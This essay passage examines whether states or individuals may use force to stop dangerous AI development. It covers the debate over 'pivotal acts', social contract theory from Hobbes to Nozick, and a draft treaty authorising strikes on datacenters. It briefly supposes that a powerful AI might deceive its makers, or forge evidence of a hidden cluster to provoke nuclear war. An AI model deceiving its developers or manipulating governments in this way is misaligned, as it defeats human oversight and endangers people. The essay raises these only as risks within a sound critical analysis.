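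His evolutionary story is a conjecture, and the essay offers no experiments to support it. But the practical conclusion depends only on the familiar observation that people overrate arguments for giving themselves power. A should be suspicious of its own case for bombing B if the strike would also cripple a rival. This holds even if A is the only state that could strike, in which case the unilateralist's curse doesn't arise. Outsiders can help because a government that gains nothing from B's defeat is more likely to notice when A's case is weak.

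### The argument over pivotal acts

Some people who fear advanced AI have proposed that the first company to build a safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. This became the most disputed example of a "pivotal act", a term writers on AI risk use for a single drastic step that would move humanity off a dangerous path.

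The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised the plan in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), saying he had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported it. They argued that AGI could kill everyone and that, even if the first one were safe, somebody would eventually build an unsafe one, so the first company to build AGI should destroy its rivals' hardware. Critch accepted both premises but thought the conclusion did not follow, because the company would not have to act alone. Before it reached AGI, it would probably develop other surprising capabilities, and it could show them to influential outsiders who would then help regulate the technology. One sceptical commenter later conceded that governments had moved marginally closer to halting AI development, but still expected no ban.

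Critch also argued that such a plan does damage long before anyone carries it out. Rivals will hear of it from former employees, fear for their own safety and take more risks to get there first. The company's own staff will start to distrust colleagues who have doubts. Once the team has a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before someone else can respond, even though the AI might be deceiving its makers. Critch thought humanity should develop ways to forcibly shut down an out-of-control AI, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to build them.

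In a follow-up two months later, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed that many states and companies each carry out part of the change, for example by making computer networks more secure and installing emergency shut-off systems in their own jurisdictions. He admitted that coordinating this would be very difficult, but thought it safer than letting one laboratory change the whole world at once.

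Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer, and asked what violence Critch had in mind against countries that refused. The question was fair, because dividing up a coercive programme does not make it voluntary. But Critch mainly objected to one company deciding for everyone, and Yudkowsky did not show in his reply why a company should.

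Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, wrote a longer defence. He was open to gradual processes but did not want to rule out pivotal acts in advance, because he thought one would probably be necessary. He argued that extra participants and approvals could hide flaws in a plan and slow down the most careful developers, who would already be behind the careless ones. He compared this to American regulators' ban on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented any harm from bad tests but led to much more harm because there were no tests.

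Another participant answered that talk of pivotal acts makes people overlook small changes that might add up. In the related exchange *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a sceptic challenged readers to name any pivotal act in the past three billion years. A supporter replied that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without some deliberate major action.

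Much of this disagreement is about how likely disaster is if nobody takes a drastic step. Someone who thinks it almost certain will accept a large risk of error, and the formula for the curse cannot show that they are wrong to do so. But the formula still applies to their plan, because if several companies could each carry out a pivotal act, the first to act may be the one most confident in its own AI, whether or not that AI is safe. Critch was not sure whether Yudkowsky meant to recommend that AI companies destroy other people's hardware. If Yudkowsky did mean that, his own 2008 essay contains one of the better arguments against letting them do it.

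## Who has the right to use force under a social contract?

A company that destroyed its rivals' hardware would be trusting its own judgement and claiming a right to use force. Social contract theorists try to explain where such a right could come from. They imagine people living without a government, work out what each could rightly do to the others, and then ask what people would give up in return for protection.

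### Force where nobody is in charge

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), starts from the premise that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest with a trick or some help. In the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, he argues that such people attack one another for gain, for safety and for reputation. Someone who only wants to be left alone cannot be sure that his neighbours want the same, and a few enjoy conquest. The most reasonable way for him to stay safe is "anticipation", which means overpowering others until nobody left is strong enough to threaten him. Hobbes doesn't blame him for this, because where there is no common power there is no law, and without law nothing anyone does can be unjust.

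An example with invented figures illustrates Hobbes's point that fear of attack can itself give people a reason to attack. Suppose two farmers would each lose 100 if the other attacked first, and 20 if they attacked first themselves. Each should attack once he thinks the other is more than 20% likely to. At first both put the chance at 10%, so neither attacks. Then a broken fence raises one farmer's estimate to 25%, which gives him a reason to attack. The other can guess this, so he now has a reason to attack sooner. A government that punishes attackers might lower both estimates to 5% without making either farmer kinder, and then neither would gain by striking first.

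John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) describes a less lawless state of nature, where natural law already forbids people to harm one another's lives, liberty or possessions. Locke thinks everyone has the right to enforce this law, though he expected readers to find this a "very strange doctrine". If one person robs another, a third may punish the robber, but only the victim may claim damages. The punishment must fit the offence. People may also kill someone who has shown a settled intention to kill them, even before being attacked. Locke recommends government as a remedy because people who judge their own cases favour themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish others too harshly.

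Immanuel Kant thought the trouble would remain even if everyone were fair-minded. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797) he argues that people without a common authority each have the right to do what seems right and good to them, and nobody's opinion outranks anyone else's. A settler who fences a field and declares it his cannot, by his will alone, give everyone else a duty to keep off it. Only a common will, with public laws and the power to enforce them, can do that. People who cannot avoid one another therefore have a duty to form a state, and Kant says they may force a reluctant neighbour to join even if he has not attacked them.

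### What people keep once they have a government

In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes argues that people should give up their right to strike first if others do the same, but that nobody is bound to disarm alone and become prey. They cannot give up the right to resist someone who comes to kill them, even a lawful executioner, because they could gain nothing from such a promise. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, he adds that subjects owe obedience only as long as the ruler can protect them.

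Hobbes is less friendly to rebels than these passages can make him sound. In the same chapter he denies that anyone may resist the state to defend another person, guilty or innocent, because the state would then lose its means of protecting anybody. Rebels who already face execution may go on defending one another, but only until the ruler offers them a pardon. In *Part II* Hobbes argues that the ruler made no promise to the subjects and so cannot break one. If some subjects claimed that he had, no judge could settle the dispute, and they would return to fighting. The ruler also decides what endangers the peace, and may act "beforehand" to prevent it.

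Locke lets people keep more of their right to use force. They hand over the power to punish, but they may still defend themselves when an attacker leaves them no time to call on the law. A traveller may kill a robber who attacks him for his coat, because no court could restore his life if the robber killed him. But he may not kill a thief who has already escaped with everything he owns, because a court can still deal with that thief.

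If rulers attack people's rights and no judge on earth will hear the complaint, Locke allows an "appeal to heaven", in which people take up arms and leave the verdict to God. He gives this right to a single person as well as to a whole people. He argues that it would not cause constant rebellion, because it would have no effect until most people felt the harm and were tired of it. If a ruler and some of the people disagree over a serious matter on which the law is silent or doubtful, Locke says the people as a whole should judge.

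Kant rejects any right of rebellion. He argues that if a constitution allowed subjects to resist the highest authority, they would be judges in their own case against it, and that authority would no longer be the highest. Subjects may still complain and hope for reform.

### Acts that are only risky

These writers had attackers, thieves and tyrants in mind, but state B may only be careless. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how likely an act must be to harm people before it violates their rights, and he found little guidance in the natural-rights tradition. If every risk counted as a violation, nobody could drive a car. One alternative is to permit dangerous acts as long as whoever causes harm compensates the victims afterwards. Nozick objected that no payment can make up for some injuries, such as death, and that even people who were never hurt would live in fear.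 Compensation works worst for extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

He therefore allows people to prohibit acts that are too risky, but sometimes requires them to compensate the person they stop. If a law forbids an epileptic to drive, the people it makes safer owe him compensation, perhaps the cost of taxis. People owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on others or running an unusually dangerous manufacturing process, because these are not ordinary activities that nearly everyone needs. B's machine looks more like the manufacturing process. But if the ban also stopped B's hospitals from using ordinary computers, B would have a claim to compensation.

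Nozick also asks why a country may attack a neighbour that is about to invade but not one that is merely growing stronger. He suggests that people may not prohibit an act that can cause harm only if somebody later makes another serious decision to do wrong, unless the act is a planned first step towards that wrong. Buying a rifle, for example, hurts nobody unless the owner later decides to shoot. This principle protects a country that is building up its army, but it does not protect a careless B, because a pathogen can leak without any further decision. Walzer and Luban allowed early force against some hostile states but made no such exception for accidents. On Nozick's principle, it would be easier to justify preventing a dangerous enough accident than a distant war.

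Even if a ban on B's project is justified, it does not follow that everyone may enforce it. Nozick argues that if an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain fact were true, nobody may do it until they have confirmed that fact from the best position they could reasonably reach. A man who shoots a suspected murderer on a hunch has acted wrongly even if the suspect turns out to be guilty.

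Nozick uses this rule to explain how a state could arise without a social contract. People hire firms to protect them, and in each area one firm comes to dominate. It forbids outsiders to punish its clients by unreliable methods. Everyone has the right to resist such methods, but only the dominant firm is strong enough to do so across the whole area. It must compensate the outsiders for this restriction, usually by protecting them too.

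B's decision to turn the inspectors away doesn't make State A's guess about the machine any more reliable, even though B is partly to blame for A's ignorance and A could say that it has checked as well as it can.

### Few sources of force

Max Weber, in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, defined the state by its monopoly on legitimate force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky values that monopoly because people can learn the rules when force comes from only a few sources. As a child he took a simpler view from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, who wrote that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head: that government is violence. He still thinks there is some truth in this, but he also thinks most people rightly feel less endangered by someone who calls for a law than by someone who calls for violence in the street.

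His argument becomes stronger if we imagine several private enforcers. Suppose one believes that all AI research threatens humanity, and another believes that anyone who delays AI is condemning the sick to death. An AI programmer who keeps working offends the first, and if she resigns and campaigns for a ban, she offends the second. She could obey almost any single law, but she cannot obey the conflicting rules of everyone who might decide to enforce their own.

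Critics answer that lawful force is violence too. They are right, and Yudkowsky agrees. The point matters because people can support an enforced ban without admitting to themselves that enforcing it may kill someone. Governments have also committed terrible crimes under their own laws. Lawful force therefore needs a justification beyond being lawful, but it doesn't follow that private force has the same justification, since the programmer's problem would remain even if the police were as violent as any vigilante.

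A reader who lives in Russia raised a harder objection to the essay, which is that some governments make laws so that people will break them. In his account, Russia's law against fraud covers almost any commerce, so officials can prosecute whomever they like and still appear to act legally. Force under such a law comes from one source, but nobody can avoid it by obeying. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim, which he limited to states that function well. But a great many people live in states the claim doesn't cover, including some that are building advanced AI.

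### Whose estimate of the danger counts

The programmer's two enemies both believe they are saving lives. One thinks the machine will kill everyone, and the other thinks it will cure diseases. Hobbes described people without a government as "judges of the justness of their own fears", and a common judge exists to end that condition. If each side may act on its own estimate until the other is convinced, they have no common judge. A frightened person can't justify bypassing the judge by saying he is right, because the developer says the same and they disagree about who is right.

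The frightened person can find a better reply in Locke's example of the robber. Locke lets a traveller kill a robber because the law could not restore the traveller's life, and no court could remedy extinction either. But Locke also requires that there be no time to appeal to the law. The robber is an immediate threat, whereas people have been able to argue about AI in courts, parliaments and newspapers for years. Public bodies can also act before the harm occurs. A judge can order a company to stop while a case continues, and a regulator can refuse a licence. The danger of an irreversible mistake is a good argument for giving such bodies the power to act early, and for having them use it on less evidence than they would need to punish someone.

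The judge may also have an interest in the outcome. A government that pays for B's machine, or wants it for its own army, is a poor judge of whether it is safe. Locke made this complaint against absolute monarchs, who judge their own cases and answer to nobody. Kant has no good reply to it, because he requires subjects to accept the verdict of the authority they accuse. The complaint supports an independent regulator where courts, legislatures and voters can check one another, and is a strong objection to letting the government judge where they can't.

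Another reader asked Yudkowsky what should happen "when the Law refuses to act", given how much AI companies can spend on influencing politicians. Money can corrupt a legislature, but someone who has lost a vote, even an unfair one, can still sue, publish her evidence, campaign and vote again, unlike someone whom no judge will hear. If the government jailed her for doing so, her case would begin to look like the ones Locke had in mind.

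### The claim that developers broke the contract first

Some people argue that developers have already released everyone from the social contract, which also protected the developers, by exposing the whole world to a risk of death without asking permission. Governments have let this happen, and a state that fails to protect its people has no claim to their obedience. On this view, the people recover the right to defend themselves by force.

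The complaint about consent is the strongest part of this argument. Yudkowsky thinks a product that endangers only customers who know the risk is normally their own business. If it harms people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, a city or country can regulate it. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, it is a matter for treaties. Nobody has asked those people whether they accept the risk of superintelligence. A developer could answer that nobody holds a worldwide vote before opening an airport, because societies set limits on acceptable risk by law and people consent to that system rather than to each flight. But a company that believes its product has a real chance of killing everyone can hardly treat it as an ordinary risk. One reader told Yudkowsky that without AI everyone now alive will be dead within a century, whereas with it they may not be. That is a reason to ask people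 whether they want to take the gamble, but it doesn't give anyone the right to decide for them.

It is less clear that the developers have broken a contract. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes says that where the ruler has made no rule, subjects may do as they think best, and Yudkowsky himself complains that the law he wants does not exist. Locke could reply that natural law forbids people to endanger one another's lives, whatever the statutes say. Even if he is right, other members of the contract may not punish the developers themselves. A murderer clearly breaks the contract, but his neighbours may not hang him, because they gave up the right to punish murderers themselves. One member's breach lets the others take a case to the authorities, but their agreement with one another remains in force.

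The argument about failed protection relies on Hobbes, who ties obedience to the ruler's *ability* to protect. A government that can arrest people and close factories has that ability. The government may misuse it by deciding that a danger is small, but Hobbes left that decision to the ruler. A more careful version of the argument is that having a working police force doesn't help if the machine is about to kill everyone. That may be a fair reading of Hobbes, who held that no one can give up the right to save their own life.

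If the contract has ended, however, it has ended for the developers too. They and their employees would regain their own right to strike first, and the most obvious threat to them would be the people planning to attack them. No one could accuse the developers of injustice either, because Hobbes thinks injustice does not exist without a common power. Someone who relies on Hobbes therefore has to accept either that the contract holds and the government judges the danger, or that it has failed and the developers may also strike first.

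Locke's natural law avoids this result, since it binds people with or without a government. But his conditions for force are stricter. An enemy in Locke's sense has a settled design on someone's life, while a developer may sincerely expect the machine to be safe and plan to live with it. Recklessness is still a serious wrong, and Locke would let people without a government punish it in proportion, but people with a government have handed that power over. They may still defend themselves against an attack that leaves no time to appeal to the law, or make an "appeal to heaven" by resorting to force when no judge on earth can settle the dispute. Locke expected such an appeal to achieve something only when most people shared the grievance. He also proposed the people as the umpire, and they have already rejected the case of someone who acts because the public will not listen.

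### Parliament's war against Charles I

The reader who defended Parliament's war on Charles I wanted to show that legitimate force can come from norms rather than office. *Charles I, Civil War, and the Commonwealth (1625-60)* describes how the king imprisoned people without a jury trial when they refused to pay the taxes he demanded. Parliament responded in 1628 by setting out such norms in the Petition of Right, which cited Magna Carta and asserted the right to consent to taxation, the right to a fair trial and a ban on martial law for civilians. Charles accepted the Petition but then ruled for eleven years without calling a parliament, and war began in 1642.

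Parliament had a better case than most rebels because the rules were written down, the king had agreed to them, and anyone could check whether he had kept them. State A would have a similar advantage if State B had signed an inspection treaty. Someone who attacks an AI company because it ought to have obeyed a rule that no country has passed has no such advantage.

Parliament also had official authority, so it is a poor example of norms working alone. It had met for centuries, it voted the king's taxes, and many of its members had won elections. It could debate its grievances in public and command an army. Some of its authority was doubtful, since command of the militia traditionally belonged to the king. Hobbes lived through the war and blamed it on the belief that King, Lords and Commons shared sovereign power. If they did share it, neither side was simply a rebel, and there was no legal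 way to decide which was right.

Later events fit the example less well. *Was the Execution of Charles in 1649 Legal?* (2014) reports that Parliament had no clear authority to try the king. It had condemned members of his court for treason, but never a monarch. The army's supporters got a majority for the charge only after a purge of Parliament, and the organisers then struggled to find enough respectable people to run the trial. Half of England's lawyers refused to recognise the political order that followed. In 1653 Oliver Cromwell used soldiers to close what was left of Parliament, so the people who had fought for its right to consent to taxes were now under a general who could dismiss it.

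A defender of Parliament could fairly reply that its principles won in the end, because the Bill of Rights of 1689 secured several of them. But an assembly that claimed to represent the country made that settlement, so it is hard to credit it to norms without institutions. Kant had no sympathy for the experiment and wrote of his horror at the formal execution of a king, naming Charles I and Louis XVI.

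Other readers applied the argument to the American Revolution. One objected that if colonists could escape the Crown's authority by declaring themselves sovereign, any individual could do the same. Another asked whether Britain stopped being legitimate when it lost its monopoly on force, or earlier, when rebellion first became possible. A reply pointed out that the colonists instead claimed specific rights with precedents in English law, and that they needed that law to survive so people could keep their property afterwards. If the ability to rebel successfully were enough to make a rebellion legitimate, every successful coup would have been legitimate from the moment it could succeed.

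### States without a common judge

Nobody stands above A and B as a government stands above its citizens. Hobbes wrote that rulers live in the "posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointed at one another. The four accounts mostly give A more freedom to use force than a resident of B who is equally afraid of B's machine.

| | A resident of B | The government of A |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | May not attack while B's government can protect her | May strike first, and so may B |
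| Locke | May defend herself if there is no time to appeal | May punish B for a wrong, in proportion |
| Kant | May complain | May act if B prepares for war, but not because B is careless |
| Nozick | May not act on her own unreliable judgement | May stop a risk that is great enough, if it has checked properly |

Hobbes is the most permissive. He writes that rulers who weaken their neighbours out of fear, by open force or secret means, do so justly if they have no other security. B would have the same right against A, so the permission gives A no reason to expect other states to take its side.

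Hobbes limits the excuses for breaking a promise. Where no power can enforce an agreement, a reasonable suspicion can cancel it, but the suspicion must rest on something new. If A already distrusted B when they signed an inspection treaty, A can't later use the same distrust to escape it, but B's refusal to admit the inspectors would be a new reason for suspicion.

Hobbes also explains why kings need a ruler over them less than individuals do. Their rivalry still lets their subjects farm, trade and build, so it doesn't cause the misery of life without government. This was a reasonable argument about seventeenth-century armies, but it is weaker if one laboratory's accident could kill people in every country. He thought individuals needed a common power partly because the weakest could kill the strongest, and a small state with a dangerous enough machine could likewise destroy a large one.

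Locke also thinks independent governments live in a state of nature, but that promises bind them there. B would do wrong by breaking an inspection treaty, and A could punish it even though the two share no common government. A would still be judging its own case, which Locke thought people do badly. He also gives a conqueror rights only over people who took part in the wrong or agreed to it, which protects much the same people as McMahan's account of liability.

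Yudkowsky's account runs into a similar difficulty when it extends from citizens to states. Within a state, the person who can avoid the force is usually the person it would fall on. If state A warns state B that it will strike a facility unless B complies, B's government decides whether to comply, but the night shift at the facility may die if it refuses. The warning makes the strike more predictable for these workers, who can stay home if their government tells them about it, but they can't make B comply. If every worried state may use force to enforce its own rule, people must also learn the rules of nearly two hundred governments, several of which disagree.

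Within two years, Kant changed his emphasis on whether states may strike first. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he considered whether small states may attack a neighbour that has grown frighteningly powerful but has not harmed them. He answered that a state which announced such a policy would only bring the danger on sooner, because the stronger neighbour would strike first. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797) he says that states without a common law have a "right of prevention" when another state is the first to prepare for war, and that even a threatening growth in a neighbour's power can make an attack legitimate. These passages are hard to reconcile, but the best reading is probably that the later text describes a lawless condition which Kant thinks states have a duty to leave, and in which their rights are only provisional. In the earlier essay, though, he denies that anyone may force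 states into a larger union, because states, unlike individuals, already have laws of their own.

Nozick's protection firms suggest a way to get part of a common judge without a world government. Suppose the strongest states agreed to stop anyone, including A, from bombing a suspected laboratory on its own guess. They could claim the ordinary right to resist unreliable methods, provided that their own were better, and they would have the strength to enforce it. But Nozick's dominant firm has to protect the people it disarms. If these states grounded A's aircraft and never investigated B's machine, they would leave A exposed to the danger without the protection they owed it.

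## Can a treaty authorise force against a state that never joined it?

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that six months was far too short. He expected that anyone who built a superhuman AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth, so he wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

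Yudkowsky added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* took this as a call to threaten countries with nuclear weapons. He rejected that reading two days after his article appeared. He explained that treaty members would attack with conventional weapons, and the nuclear risk was that the other country might retaliate. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. His wording fits this explanation, but the same sentence also ranked preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, so a hurried reader could easily have read it as VICE did.

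He conceded more on the legal side. He agreed with critics that most treaties bind only their signatories, and called it "extraordinary" for an alliance to announce that it would strike a state that had not joined. But he thought a ban could not work if every country had to join voluntarily. Scher and colleagues give a reason, estimating that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

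Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent, but Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and Israel had not.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* gives a different example, in which North Korea, with about fifty nuclear bombs, steals AI chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. It proposes that diplomats tell North Korea that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. It considers a nuclear response unlikely, but accepts the risk. It calls for a blunt warning because vague ones have helped to start wars. On one view, for example, Hitler misread Britain's polite warnings about Poland in 1939.

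The theft makes this example easier to judge, because North Korea would have wronged somebody regardless of any danger from superintelligence. A country that made its own chips and broke no promise would be a harder case.

### Objections and replies

Critics in 2023 objected that bombing a country for breaking a treaty it never signed is not treaty enforcement. They pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members did not bomb India, Pakistan or Israel for staying outside it and building nuclear weapons.

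Defenders replied that one more nuclear arsenal adds to a danger the world has so far survived, whereas one superintelligence might be enough to kill everyone. This explains why members would want to strike, but it does not give them a right that the NPT's members lacked. Another defender asked what would happen if a country outside the Biological Weapons Convention openly flouted it. Other governments might well use force, but they would have to rely on self-defence or the Security Council for permission, not on the Convention.

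One critic reversed the roles by imagining that China decided AI was about to kill everyone and gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI, threatening to bomb Silicon Valley if it refused. The critic put the chance of US compliance below 1%. Americans would suspect a bluff and expect further ultimatums if they gave in. They would probably hide their data centres and speed up their research, hoping to find a defence. China would then have to back down or start a war, and the danger from AI might have grown in the meantime.

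This is a good argument against threatening an equal. It is weaker when a small country faces every major power, and defenders expected most small countries to give in to diplomacy or sanctions. But if a nuclear-armed country refuses to join, the members are back in China's position, and Yudkowsky's example in 2023 was Russia.

The same critic worried about false evidence. An AI that wanted a nuclear war would only have to convince governments that a hidden cluster existed, much as they were once convinced about Iraq's weapons. The worry doesn't depend on AIs scheming, because a human could also forge the evidence.

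### The draft agreement

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. They offer it as an illustration and accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus, appoint the head of a technical body and approve inspections of suspected sites. Other countries could join the agreement and be invited to the council's discussions, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them as members. Even amendments to the agreement would take effect as soon as the council agreed.

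The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² calculations in about a week and would need roughly two years to reach 10²⁴. Countries would have to keep any larger group of chips in declared and monitored facilities.

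The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much computation as the ceiling allows to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly because developers keep finding more efficient methods. On past trends, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so after one year a permitted training run could match DeepSeek-V3. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient.

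These technical limits affect when members may use force, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond them is aimed at superintelligence. Members would not have to prove a government's intent, which is usually the hardest part of justifying early force. But the same presumption would apply to a country that trained a translation system at twice the limit, using less computation than DeepSeek-V3 took, as to one trying to build a machine that could destroy humanity.

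| Under the draft by Scher and colleagues | United States or China | Another member | A state outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say over the limits | Can veto changes | Can recommend changes | None |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Only if it agrees as a council member | Must grant access within 24 hours of the council's call | Has accepted no duty to admit inspectors |
| Access to large AI clusters | Yes, under supervision | Yes, under supervision | No |
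| Exposure to force | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Protective Actions

Article XII of the draft would let any member take "Protective Actions" against another member or a non-member. These range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on AI hardware. The member would need "credible evidence" that the target was conducting, or imminently intended to conduct, activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the agreement. A state that never joined the agreement cannot violate it, so this wording treats the agreement's limits as if they already bound every state.

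The draft does not define credible evidence. Members could check one another's chip registers, training records and inspectors' reports, but would rely mostly on satellites, spies and informers to judge outsiders. Their evidence would therefore be weakest about outsiders, who also have the least say in the rules.

Force is supposed to be a last resort, after a member has tried measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But the draft waives these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Scher and colleagues think AI moves so fast that a member accused of a breach should have only five days to explain itself, and a frightened government could call almost any case time-sensitive. Even where the steps apply, a member only has to try them, so it could still use force after its appeal to the Security Council failed.

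The draft restrains the attacker in other ways. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and may not serve as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The attacker must publish its purpose, the activities it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop. It must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". That last phrase is too weak, because the laws of war forbid an attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm, even if the mission requires it.

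The attacker would have to stop once the coalition certified that the dangerous work had ended, the target had verifiably surrendered or destroyed the hardware, or the attacker itself decided the threat had passed. This gives the target a way to end the attack, but doing so may depend on inspectors. If a strike drove them out, as happened in Iran, the coalition might be unable to certify anything.

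The council would review each action afterwards. If it found the action unjustified, it could impose more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. Since the council acts by consensus, it apparently could not condemn an American or Chinese strike unless the country responsible agreed, though it could punish a smaller member for the same mistake.

A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and would remain exposed to force. Scher and colleagues cite the UN's response to North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, after it had left the NPT, as a precedent. But that response was a Security Council decision to impose sanctions, not to take military action. Their other precedents include the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and both countries belonged to the NPT. These cases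 show that powerful states sometimes attack projects they fear, but no treaty authorised force against a non-member in any of them.

Some of the need for force comes from the decision to keep AI chips. Scher and colleagues say that if countries dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far more time to respond. Their proposal keeps the chips because people benefit from existing AI. That may be a sensible trade-off, but it exposes states outside the treaty to a greater risk of attack so that members can keep using their chips.

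### The third-state rule

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that is not a party to it unless that state consents. Similarly, two neighbours cannot sign a contract that obliges a third to sell her house.

B could accept the duty without becoming a full member. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues hope that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would treat an AI agreement the same way.

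A treaty rule can also become customary law. If nearly every country banned superintelligence and treated the ban as legally binding on everyone, B might eventually be bound too, unless it had objected consistently from the start. But that would not entitle A to bomb B for breaking the rule. States may respond to a breach with countermeasures, such as suspending obligations they owe to the offender, but under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, countermeasures may not include force.

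The UN Charter is a further obstacle, because under Article 103 a state's obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other agreement. The political philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane apply this rule even to genocide in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). Some lawyers might argue that the Genocide Convention permits preventive action because its members must act to prevent genocide, but Buchanan and Keohane call this contestable because the Charter's ban on preventive force takes priority. A treaty against superintelligence would face the same difficulty. Its drafters invoke the right of self-defence, but that right does not cover a reckless training run.

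Members also could not solve the problem by threatening to bomb B unless it signed. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state joined because of a threat of force that violated the principles of the UN Charter.

A state's signature would make some difference, because a government can consent to foreign forces on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member country in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Lawyers dispute whether advance consent still counts if the government in power at the time objects. The argument might help A justify force against a member that had agreed to Article XII, but not against B, which never agreed to it.

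### The Security Council route

One of Yudkowsky's defenders suggested in 2023 that force would be legal if all the great powers supported the AI treaty and the Security Council supervised its enforcement. This is broadly right. The UN Charter, not the treaty, would then bind a state that never joined.

The Security Council has imposed duties on states regardless of which treaties they had joined. In 2004 it required every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. In 2006 it ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons, although North Korea had announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. A new resolution could similarly make the training limits binding on every state and authorise force against any state that refused inspection. But the earlier resolutions did not authorise force, and North Korea kept its weapons.

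The United States and China would need seven more votes on the Security Council and no veto from Britain, France or Russia, so they would fail if the country that refused to join was Russia or a state Russia wanted to protect. In a note to *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane cite the scholar I. L. Claude, who compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit. It stops the Council from acting when great powers are in sharp conflict, because acting then might be more dangerous than doing nothing. Yudkowsky would accept that danger because he thinks everyone dies otherwise, but a government that puts the risk of that at 1% has much more reason to want the veto.

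### The strikes on Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, which had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia helped broker a deal under which Syria joined the convention, and inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The Security Council warned that it would impose measures if Syria broke the deal, but any use of force would have needed another vote.

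Sarin killed more than eighty people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The United States blamed the Syrian government and fired 59 cruise missiles at an air base. A year later, after an attack in Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites that they linked to chemical weapons. The Security Council authorised neither operation. Between the two strikes, Russia used its veto to end the UN-backed investigation into who was responsible for such attacks.

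These strikes are probably the best precedent for enforcing a widely shared rule without permission. Nearly every country, including Syria, had accepted the ban on chemical weapons, and the strikes were brief and limited. Many Western governments supported them. When Russia asked the Council to condemn the 2018 operation, only three of the fifteen members voted in favour. As with Kosovo, though, the failed vote did not amount to permission.

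The attackers did not agree on a legal basis. In 2018, Britain claimed a right of humanitarian intervention, which it said required convincing evidence of extreme suffering, no practicable alternative, and force limited to relieving that suffering. More than 130 developing countries had rejected such a right in 2000. The United States never set out a detailed case under international law for its 2017 strike.

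The Syrian precedent helps A less than it might seem to, because Syria had joined the treaty it was accused of breaking and chemical weapons had already killed people there. With superintelligence, treaty members would have to strike before anyone had been hurt, and they might have no earlier victims as evidence that the danger was real.

International inspectors were arriving in Syria to investigate the Douma attack when the missiles landed in 2018. They later found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used chlorine as a weapon there, and in 2023 investigators attributed the attack to the Syrian air force. The three governments were apparently right about who was responsible, but they acted before the inspectors could check. The 2017 strike had failed to stop the chemical attacks.

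### Answering for force before and after

Buchanan and Keohane wanted to permit some preventive force without leaving each state to judge its own case. Under their 2004 proposal, a state that wanted to act would first make a contract with a diverse group of other states and present its evidence to the Security Council. It would agree in advance to let an impartial body check afterwards whether its claims had been accurate and its force proportionate. The state would face penalties if it failed either test.

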